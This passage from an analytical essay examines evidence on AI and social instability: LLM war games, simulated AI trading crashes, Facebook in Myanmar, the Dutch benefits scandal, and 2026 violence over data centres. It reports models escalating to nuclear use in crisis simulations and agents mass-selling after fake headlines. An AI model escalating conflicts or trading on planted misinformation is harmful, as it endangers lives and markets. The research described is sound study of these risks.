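These calculations also leave out everyone else who is trying to persuade. If two parties have equally good chatbots, their effects may largely cancel out, as those of rival advertising often do. A bias shared by several popular chatbots would not cancel out, nor would one in the only chatbot most people use. The 12.9-point effect that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured straight after a conversation could decide a close vote the next day if enough people had such conversations, but not a vote ten months later.

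Experiments also miss effects that reach the control group, because they only compare people who receive a treatment with people who don't. If feeds reward angry posts, politicians may become angrier, and newspapers will report what they say. People who have switched off the algorithm, or never joined the platform, will hear the angrier politicians too. The experiment would then find no difference between the groups even if the algorithm had changed the whole country's politics. The finding on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 is open to this objection, which a larger sample would not remove.

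Averages can hide rare cases as well. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a feed pushes one user in 20,000 towards political violence and has no effect on the rest. Among 100 million users that would be 5,000 people, enough to destabilise a country. An experiment with 5,000 participants would most likely include none of them. Chatbots might talk a similar number of people out of violence, and an experiment of that size would probably miss that too.

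Societies can also respond in ways that individuals in an experiment cannot. Voters can punish a party for using chatbots, rivals can expose a biased chatbot, and courts and election officials can keep working even when many people distrust them. A fall in trust among a thousand survey participants shows that public trust could weaken, but not how much trust a country can lose before these safeguards fail.

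How much harm extra hostility does probably depends on the country. Nearly all of these experiments took place in rich democracies with working courts and many sources of news. A small increase in hostility may matter much less there than in a country already close to mass violence, such as Myanmar when Facebook was its main source of online news. An ethics committee would be unlikely to let researchers test this by adding hostile posts to people's feeds in such a country.

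## Simulations of war and financial crisis

Researchers can't start a nuclear crisis or crash a stock market to see how AI would affect it, so they simulate these events with AI models acting as national leaders or traders. They can repeat the same simulated crisis many times and change one condition at a time, but the results depend on the rules the simulation's designers write.

### How a language-model war game works

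*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a game that later studies have copied and criticised. Eight copies of one model each governed a fictional country with its own history, goals and army. A game lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. Each turn, a model wrote out its private reasoning, then picked up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. It could also send messages to other countries. A separate model summarised the consequences, and every country received the summary before the next turn.

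The researchers scored each action by its severity:

| Type of action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

A country that made one peace offer, one show of strength and one non-violent escalation in a day would score −2 + 4 + 12 = 14. Five non-violent escalations count as much as one nuclear strike, so the totals depend heavily on the researchers' judgement of how severe each type of action is.

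All five models escalated at the start, and none calmed down significantly over the 14 days. With GPT-3.5, the average escalation score rose from 10 to 26 in a scenario where nobody had attacked anyone. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's actions in that scenario, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm used nuclear weapons in 7% of its actions. These models are now obsolete, but the last result still shows how much a model's behaviour in a crisis can depend on its training.

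### Newer models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games, each with two models leading rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only a description of each action.

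In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the rung for using tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones meant for the battlefield) or a higher rung. The results for each model were:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic attack or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

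These figures overstate how often the models deliberately used nuclear weapons. Some of the rungs above tactical use are only threats. The program also sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent accidents and misunderstandings. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way, after it had chosen extreme but lower rungs. Only Gemini chose all-out war itself. A critique on LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 such accidents and objects that Payne included them in the models' totals.

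Accidents don't explain all of the escalation. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when it was losing, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly through restraint, but won six of its eight games with a deadline by escalating much further. A developer who tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it far safer than it was. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may account for some of the difference.

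Escalating was also often good play under the rules, because the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model playing a president also has no family or city to lose. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that models may lack anything equivalent.

### How much depends on the set-up

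League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, let models set their own goals and describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. Models playing two nuclear powers with a border dispute found a way out of the crisis, and did so again when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran just a few games of each kind and cannot tell whether their results differ from Payne's because the models set their own goals or because they chose their moves freely.

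Small changes in wording can matter as much. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B. Adding fewer than 50 words to the roughly 1,800 words of instructions, asking the model to consider de-escalation before acting, cut the average escalation score from 6.4 to 2.8 and eliminated nuclear strikes. Making the model's output less random cut the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result is less reassuring than that, because a careless or aggressive official could probably increase escalation just as easily with a similarly small change.

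*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for single decisions instead of having them play a whole game. In 76 crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use more than 1.9% of the time. When a model answered the same question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases, so one run is weak evidence of how a model will behave.

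Those rates look far lower than Payne's, but part of the gap comes from the number of decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, which gives two players 32 chances to use a nuclear weapon. If each chance carried an independent 1.9% risk, the risk for the whole game would be

1 − 0.981³² ≈ 46%

A model that seems safe in a single answer could therefore be dangerous in a long crisis.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests that models escalate because they have learned from a literature that covers threats and deterrence much more than how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. It also warns that games between models show how models behave but reveal little about how a crisis between human leaders would unfold.

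### Models compared with people

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares how 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models simulating such teams responded to the same fictional crisis. In the scenario, an American carrier group faced Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, then an AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Players could choose among 21 actions over two rounds. The models chose actions about as often as the experts did for 16 of the 21 with GPT-3.5, for 10 with GPT-4 and for 9 with GPT-4o.

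The models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, and the simulated players hardly disagreed with each other. In a real team, one stubborn person might talk the others out of a strike, and these simulations would miss that. The experts faced no real danger, so even their choices are an uncertain guide to what a government would do.

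NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic war game in which players from NATO countries faced a Russian team run by AI, which kept up effective pressure on them. A game between people and AI is closer to a real crisis than one between two models, but a military is more likely to use AI as an adviser than as an opponent.

Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" and that models already advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear decisions. In a real chain of command, an officer or a president can reject a model's advice. But officials work under pressures that these games leave out, such as exhaustion, fear of looking weak and too little time to check a confidently worded recommendation.

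Researchers can also use war games to examine whether competition over AI itself leads to conflict. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games in which people played the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. Players often split into national blocs, and the bloc that was losing the race used military force to stop the other from deploying its most advanced AI. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach and vulnerable to deception. This fits Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's emphasis on rivalry between states. However, the evidence is what three organisers remembered, and they had designed the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks.

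### Why traders with similar models sell together

One trader's mistake rarely moves a large market, because other traders make the opposite mistake. But if thousands of traders use similar AI models and read the same news, they may all make the same mistake at once. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this with a formula:

variance of the average deviation = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

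A deviation is the part of a trade not explained by the gap between the price and the asset's true value. N is the number of traders, σ² is the variance of one trader's deviations, and ρ is the correlation between different traders' deviations. As more traders join, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second stays the same.

When Ross and colleagues tested seven models on 64 trading situations, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. With 100 traders, the variance would be about 0.010, nearly 50 times what it would be if the traders acted independently. More capable models behaved more alike, and models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. If this holds beyond these seven models, banks that buy models from different suppliers could still sell at the same time.

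AI traders that act alike can also make a market's prices more accurate. Ross and colleagues simulated trading in a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The more random traders they replaced with AI, the more closely the price followed the true value. They then gave every AI trader the same false commentary, claiming that the asset was worth 25% to 30% less than its displayed value and telling the models to trade accordingly. In a market with only AI traders, pricing errors were then five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. This was a severe test, since real misinformation is seldom so uniform or so explicit about how to trade.

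### A fake headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, come closest to showing how such behaviour could cause a crash. They first measured how three recent models managed a shareholding. All three models sold everything after one fake headline, and did so again after reading a fake press release from 2000 that had wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes.

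Wang and Saxena then put agents that made the same decisions into a simulated market. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run, because each agent sold its whole holding in one order and all the orders arrived at nearly the same time. In another test, with no false news, the agents used a model that sold when prices fell, and they deepened a 9.2% drop, about the size of the 2010 flash crash, to 17.3%.

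The trading pause that American exchanges use for large stocks did not start in any of the 300 runs with the fake headline. Two other safeguards removed both effects: an automatic halt that froze an agent's orders without input from the model, and fixed loss limits outside the model's control. Wang and Saxena examined the code of seven published trading systems and found that none enforced such limits.

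But loss limits need careful design. *Agentic Trading* (2026) warns that if many agents have orders to sell at the same loss, those orders could trigger together and push prices down further. A limit that stops an agent from trading is safer in this respect than one that makes it sell.

The effect of 400 agents depends on their share of trading, and other experiments give reasons to doubt that AI traders would be worse than human ones. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), models usually priced assets close to their true value and produced weaker bubbles than people do. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites Federal Reserve experiments in which models followed the crowd less than people did. The survey found no study that had measured herding by AI agents in a live market. Models may well trade more steadily than people on ordinary days but still fail together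 when they share a false belief.

### Losses spreading from AI companies

A financial crisis could also start with the companies that build AI. In her October 2026 article, Georgieva described an industry in which large cloud companies invest in AI developers, which buy computing capacity from the same companies. In a hypothetical case, a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer that pays it $8 billion a year for computing. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses both its investment and a major customer, but it still has to repay what it borrowed to build data centres. The largest cloud companies' share of new investment-grade bonds, the safer kind of corporate debt, has risen from under 1% to 10% in two years.

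In the IMF's severe scenario, disappointing revenue or an alarming incident causes share prices to fall, and losses spread through these linked and heavily indebted firms. The losses could reach around the world because investors in many countries own AI assets. Georgieva also describes a major cyberattack on payments, trading or access to deposits. It would cause immediate losses, and people who could not reach their money might lose confidence in otherwise sound banks. She recommends capital requirements, limits on concentrated lending and tests of whether banks can keep operating during an attack.

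Georgieva warns that these things could happen but doesn't say how likely they are. A deep financial crisis would probably affect social stability most if it came on top of other harms, because people would lose their jobs just as governments had less money to help them.

### Comparisons with real events

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American shares briefly lost nearly $1 trillion in value. Trading programs simpler than today's language models made the fall worse. The two main American market regulators reported in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that the trouble began when one fund company's program rapidly sold $4.1 billion of stock futures. Prices started to recover after an automatic five-second pause in futures trading. The episode supports Wang and Saxena's finding that automated selling can trigger more selling and that a simple halt can stop it. The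 crash was over within the day and caused no wider crisis.

The cyberattack scenario had a partial test in October 2026. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would strike before websites could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation.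 A simulation that left out these defensive measures would have predicted a much worse outcome.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows a danger that the war games barely address. Palantir's Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed the school strike on outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that had been ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

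AI's part in the strike remains disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, and said a human makes the final decision.

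That human decision is a safeguard only if people have time to make it. At a thousand targets a day, a single team working around the clock would have about 86 seconds for each target, while a hundred teams would have nearly two and a half hours. War games measure whether a model recommends escalation, so they would not detect an old map or a rushed check that puts a school on a target list.

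## Case reports: Myanmar, the Netherlands and the violence of 2026

Unlike simulations, case reports can show real ways that AI systems lead to social harm, but they cannot show how often this happens, because investigators mostly write up the systems that went wrong. Causes are also hard to separate in a single case. In Myanmar, for example, we cannot observe what would have happened without Facebook.

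### Facebook's ranking in Myanmar

In 2013 a SIM card in Myanmar cost more than $200. Foreign phone companies entered the market the next year, and the price fell to about $1.50. By 2018 between 18 and 20 million of the country's roughly 53 million people used Facebook, and many of them knew no other part of the internet.

A ranking program chose which posts each user saw first. In simplified form, it estimated how likely the user was to react to a post in each possible way and added up the results:

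score = Σ (weight of a reaction × chance that the user reacts in that way)

The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook began in 2017 to give emoji reactions, such as an angry face, five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. Suppose a post about rice prices has a 10% chance of getting a like and a 1% chance of getting an emoji reaction. Its score is 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15. A post that accuses Muslim shopkeepers of a crime has a 4% chance of a like and a 6% chance of an angry face, so its score is 0.04 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.34. The accusation ranks higher even though slightly fewer people react to it. The program could therefore promote posts that attacked the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine, without having any rule about them.

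Human reviewers might have removed the worst of these posts, but Facebook had hardly any who could read them. A 2018 Reuters investigation found that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for the company spoke Burmese. It also found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims that were still online in August 2018.

Fighting between Buddhists and Muslims in Myanmar's Rakhine state in 2012 drove about 140,000 people from their homes, most of them Rohingya. In July 2014 a false rumour that a Muslim tea-shop owner in Mandalay had raped a Buddhist employee spread on Facebook, and two men died in the riots that followed. On 25 August 2017, Rohingya militants attacked about 30 police posts and an army base, killing 12 members of the security forces. The army responded by burning villages, raping women and killing civilians across northern Rakhine.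 More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh within a year. In 2018 the United Nations' Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar considered an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative.

None of this brought down the government, which defended the army's conduct to the rest of the world. Facebook removed the account of the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, on the day the Mission published its main findings. He seized power in a coup in February 2021, and the country fell into civil war. The coup followed an election that the army's allies had lost badly, so there is little reason to attribute it to Facebook's news feed.

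### How much of the killing was due to the ranking?

The Mission held the army responsible and called for its top generals to be investigated for genocide. It described Facebook as a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate, and called the company's response "slow and ineffective". When the Mission's members reported a post that called a human rights worker a traitor for supposedly helping them, Facebook replied that the post did not break its rules.

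The Mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, had told reporters in March 2018 that social media played a "determining role" in Myanmar. In its written findings, the Mission was more careful and asked for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence. People often quote Darusman's remark as if it were one of those findings.

Facebook commissioned its own assessment from the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), which published *Human Rights Impact Assessment: Facebook in Myanmar* in 2018. BSR found that people had used the platform to spread hate and that posts were linked to violence offline. Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to prevent this. But BSR focused on what Facebook should do next, such as enforcing its content rules and preparing for the 2020 election, and did not try to measure how much the platform's ranking had contributed.

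Amnesty International made the strongest case against the ranking in *The Social Atrocity* (2022). It concluded that the algorithms of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had "substantially contributed" to the atrocities by promoting hateful posts. Amnesty relied partly on internal documents leaked by a former employee, Frances Haugen. In one, from 2019, staff wrote that core features of the product, including its pursuit of engagement, were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on the platform. According to another, more than 70% of the views of a video featuring Wirathu, a monk known for preaching against Muslims, came from people to whom Facebook had suggested it after they watched something else.

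Those documents are good evidence that Facebook's systems spread hateful material to people who had not looked for it. They don't show how much the ranking increased the amount of it that people in Myanmar saw in 2017, or whether anyone who saw it then attacked a neighbour.

The army also had its own propaganda operation. The New York Times reported in October 2018 that as many as 700 military personnel had worked on it, running Facebook pages that seemed to belong to fans of pop stars and other celebrities and using them to post against the Rohingya. Followers of those pages would have seen such posts even in a purely chronological feed. Ranking could have shown the posts to more people, but a social network without AI would still have been useful to the army.

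The persecution was also much older than Facebook. The army had driven more than 200,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh in 1978 and a similar number in the early 1990s, and a 1982 law denied most of them citizenship. Very few people in Myanmar were online during the violence of 2012. Mass violence against the Rohingya therefore did not require engagement ranking. Ranking was not enough on its own either, since Facebook ranked posts by engagement in nearly every country and very few had comparable violence.

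Studies of other countries give some idea of how much propaganda can add to violence. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, a radio station urged its listeners to kill Tutsis. Hills blocked the signal in some villages, which allowed David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) to estimate that the broadcasts accounted for about 10% of participation in the violence. In Germany, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2021) found that when anti-refugee posts were common, attacks on refugees rose more in towns with heavier Facebook use, and that this link weakened during internet outages. Both studies measure the effect of a medium as a whole. A similar study of Myanmar, perhaps using the dates when phone towers went up, would still not separate the effect of Facebook's ranking of posts from that of everything else on the site.

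The Mandalay riots offer a rough test of Facebook's role. The authorities blocked Facebook and the rioting stopped, but they also imposed a curfew, which might have been enough to stop it by itself.

Facebook's ranking of posts probably gave the army's propaganda a larger audience, and it may have led more civilians to join in the violence or ignore it. But the soldiers who did most of the killing in 2017 were following orders, and the army would quite likely have attacked without Facebook. The case shows that a feed can add to mass violence in a country with weak courts and few rival media, although nobody can measure how much it added.

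The Rohingya have received almost no compensation. Amnesty reported that refugees in Bangladesh asked Meta to pay for a $1 million education project in their camps, and that the company refused.

### How the Dutch tax authority scored parents

Parents in the Netherlands who work or study can claim a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on the parents' own estimates, and checks them later. In 2013, after a gang used Bulgarian migrants to collect benefits fraudulently, politicians demanded a crackdown. The authority began using a risk classification model the same year.

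Officials trained the model on past applications that they had judged correct or incorrect. The model scored each new application or change, and staff reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the reviewers received no explanation of why an application had scored highly, so they knew only that it was supposed to be suspicious.

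The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, since an applicant's right to the benefit did not depend on it. The newspaper Trouw reported that people with low incomes also got higher scores. They were entitled to larger payments, so their errors involved more money.

A high score led to a review. If the review found that parents had failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill themselves, or that a signature was missing, officials often demanded the whole year's benefit back. For many families this came to tens of thousands of euros. The authority labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence and then refused them an affordable repayment plan. People lost homes and jobs, and marriages broke up.

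The government at first expected to compensate about 26,000 parents. By 2025 close to 70,000 had applied, and officials had recognised roughly 40,000 as victims. The scandal is most notorious for the more than 1,600 children from affected families whom child-protection services had placed in care. But a 2022 comparison by Statistics Netherlands found no sign that affected families lost their children more often than similar families did, so some of those children would probably have gone into care anyway.

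### Why the Dutch government resigned

The families' lawyer, a few members of parliament and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws spent years uncovering what had happened. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017 over its treatment of more than 200 families. One of the authority's own lawyers advised it that year to compensate them, but its managers did not follow the advice.

A parliamentary committee concluded in its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021.

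The resignation was a serious political event but a mild form of instability. An election was already due two months later. Rutte's party won it and gained a seat, and the same four parties formed the next government after a record 299 days of negotiation. Until then, the old ministers ran the country as caretakers during the pandemic. Parents received at least €30,000 each, and the total cost to the state runs to billions of euros. Pieter Omtzigt, one of the MPs who had exposed the scandal, founded a party that promised better government and won 20 of 150 seats in 2023.

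The Dutch case is evidence against the simplest stories of how unfair algorithms lead to collapse. Bohdal and colleagues describe bias that compounds while no auditor, court or journalist steps in. In the Netherlands all three eventually stepped in, though it took about seven years. Trust in parliament fell sharply after 2020, but the scandal's share of that fall is unclear because much else happened in those years, including lockdowns and high inflation.

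### The algorithm and the law

Many people outside the Netherlands know this as the story of a racist algorithm, but the model did not write the law or send the bills. It helps to write out what a family could expect to lose:

expected loss = chance of a review × chance that the review finds an error × amount reclaimed

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model raises a family's chance of a review from 5% to 10%, and that 40% of reviews find some error. For a typical error, a proportionate rule would reclaim €500, while the all-or-nothing rule would reclaim €20,000.

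| | Family's expected loss without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate rule | €10 | €20 |
| All-or-nothing rule | €400 | €800 |

The harsh rule contributes more to the loss here, since it multiplies the loss by 40 while the model only doubles it. But the model adds €400 under the harsh rule and €10 under the other, so there is no single correct way to divide the loss between rule and model. The harsh rule explains why an error was ruinous, and the model helps explain why some groups were ruined more than others.

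Officials also found many of the victims without the model. One team investigated whole childcare agencies that it suspected of fraud, then stopped payments to hundreds of their customers at once. The authority kept a separate blacklist of people suspected of fraud, which eventually held about 270,000 names. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, also contributed to the harm by upholding the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. It later admitted that it had done so for too long.

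Australia's "Robodebt" scheme wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people who had received welfare. It used simple arithmetic, spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so a government can cause this kind of disaster without machine learning. In both the Dutch and Australian schemes, the state assumed people were cheating and made it hard for them to prove otherwise. Many other governments score benefit claims for risk, and nobody has a reliable count of how many have harmed people in this way.

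### Groups against data centres

The most visible opposition to AI in 2026 was to data centres, which house the servers on which companies train and run AI models. They need a lot of land, water and electricity. Data Center Watch, a project of the company 10a Labs, tracks the American groups that oppose them. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found 142 groups. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the number had grown from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the figures for the second quarter.

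| Period | Groups at the end | Projects blocked or delayed | Value of those projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to early 2025 | 142 | – | $64 billion |
| 2025 | 396 | 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 833 | 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 843 | 45 | $68 billion |

The number of groups more than doubled in one quarter and then rose by only ten in the next. The jump may partly reflect how the project finds or defines a group. In May 2026 another article in Fortune (2026), also the source of the project totals for 2025, put the number at just 188.

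The figures for blocked and delayed projects need similar care, because protesters did not stop every project counted. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) pointed out that Data Center Watch had compiled its first report with the help of language models, and that slow permits or changes in regulation had caused many of the delays. Some projects on the list had no local opponents. 10a Labs also sells its full reports, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The broad trend is still believable, because opposition groups now exist in every state except Hawaii.

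Nearly all of this opposition is lawful. People sign petitions, speak at planning meetings and campaign for ballot measures or temporary building bans. TechSpot reports that one petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures. On 18 July 2026, a national day of action targeted 120 construction projects in 37 states. The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* describes how Humans First, a right-wing group, announced the protests and people from the left joined in. This is some comfort to anyone worried about affective polarisation, since a shared opponent brought the two sides together.

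### Threats and attacks

Some disputes over data centers have become uglier. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports that local officials have received threats and that police have arrested residents at public meetings. The threats and the arrests belong in separate categories, because a threat against an official is an attempt to govern by fear, whereas police may arrest someone at a meeting merely for refusing to stop talking.

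The most serious incident took place in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. Federal prosecutors allege that a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He then allegedly went to the company's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), police found him with kerosene and a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

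The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, a term that includes firebombs under American law, according to the complaint from the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). California prosecutors charged him with trying to murder Altman and a security guard, according to Global News' *Attempted murder charge laid in attack on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home* (2026). He pleaded not guilty in state court in May to attempted murder and attempted arson, Newsday reported. In July a court heard that he had a mental health diagnosis, and his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that his preliminary hearing was set for 19 August. The law presumes him innocent.

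Two days after the firebomb, someone fired a gun at the same house. Police arrested two suspects, and nobody was hurt in either incident. The shooting is weaker evidence of hostility to AI. Altman is also rich and famous, so the choice of target does not establish a motive.

In September vandals in Montreal smashed windows at Mila, Quebec's AI institute, and painted slogans on its walls, including a call to "burn the data centers". They also damaged a nearby AI company's building. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, quotes a police spokesperson who put the number of people involved at about ten. Police questioned a 25-year-old woman and let her go. "Ransack" overstates the damage police described, which was to windows and walls. Mila was an odd target for people afraid of AI, since its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning about the technology.

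These three incidents involved around 13 suspects, while one petition drew half a million signatures. The violence so far has been much less than in the Swing riots of 1830. But a few people can do great harm, and murdering an executive or burning down a laboratory would have changed the politics of AI more than any petition.

### Police who watch the critics

The response to violence can do political damage even when the violence is rare. In December 2025 a police intelligence centre in Philadelphia warned other forces that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in attacking data centres. Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained the bulletin and reported on it in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*. The centre had collected social media posts by critics of AI, including a Facebook meme and references to a fictional war on machines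 in the novel *Dune*. It admitted that it had no specific information about any plan to attack a data centre in the area, but it still listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning protest of a kind the American constitution protects, as an indicator of risk.

The police were right that an attack was possible, but the April attack does not show that memes are a useful way to find attackers. It happened on the other side of the country and targeted a man's home and office. With perhaps a dozen violent people among hundreds of thousands of critics, nearly everyone such a search flags will be harmless. If a search caught all 12 attackers and wrongly flagged just 1% of 500,000 peaceful critics, 5,000 of the 5,012 people on its list would be innocent.

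Pennsylvania had already made this mistake by 2010, when its governor apologised because the state had paid a private firm for reports on activists, including opponents of gas drilling. Such surveillance is far less extreme than the automated repression that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it still harms stability if it frightens people away from meetings and petitions.

### Jobs, buildings or fear of the future

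Most of the motives that people have given for the events of 2026 suggest causes other than AI deployment.

Job losses hardly feature in these cases, although they are the best-studied way that AI deployment could lead to instability. None of the reports on the three attacks describes a suspect who had lost work to AI, and American unemployment was low throughout the year. Job losses may still explain some of the general hostility to AI companies, but nobody has shown that people who lost work to AI are more likely to join a group opposing a data centre.

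Most of the organised groups object to the data centres as buildings. Data Center Watch found that the common complaints were about electricity bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of green space. Residents have fought warehouses, wind farms and motorways for similar reasons. On this reading, AI matters mainly because companies want so many large buildings for it at once. Fortune (2026) reports that the biggest American technology companies have set aside $725 billion for investment in 2026, most of it for data centres.

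The same article cites a survey in which only 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one. This is weak evidence that opponents care about something larger than noise and water, because most Americans don't live near a data centre and we would need the share among supporters for comparison. If that is also 8%, living nearby makes no difference to people's views. Many opponents are also fighting a centre that hasn't been built yet, and a new one can raise electricity bills for households far away.

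If the allegations are true, the most likely motive for the most serious attack was an expectation of future harm from AI. According to court documents that Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) describe, the man accused of firebombing Altman's home had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". Jedlička's theory of a social singularity predicts that some people will react to an event before it happens. The man's reported psychosis makes the motive less certain, because delusions often take their themes from the news, and in another decade he might have fixated on something else. Millions of people have also heard warnings about extinction from AI without attacking anyone.

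The AI industry, and not only its critics, may add to this fear. Experts quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism* (Combs, 2026) think that presenting AI as both inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. This fits the experiments in which people who read that AI would replace workers became less willing to engage in politics. Most people who think politics is useless take no part in it, but a few may conclude that violence is their only option.

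Local governments are acting on expectations too. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes towns and counties that restricted data centres before any company had proposed one. Harpersville in Alabama did so because developers had approached its neighbours. These restrictions are a peaceful form of the same process, and they give worried residents an alternative to despair.

Such measures will probably calm people only if they work. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began a few weeks later anyway, according to Fortune. The history of resistance to earlier machines suggests that people turn to violence when peaceful means fail, although nobody has reported violence in Saline. If fear of the future drives the few who do attack, slowing deployment would stop them only if it also convinced them that the future was not yet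 decided.

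## Slowing deployment by law, tax and bargaining

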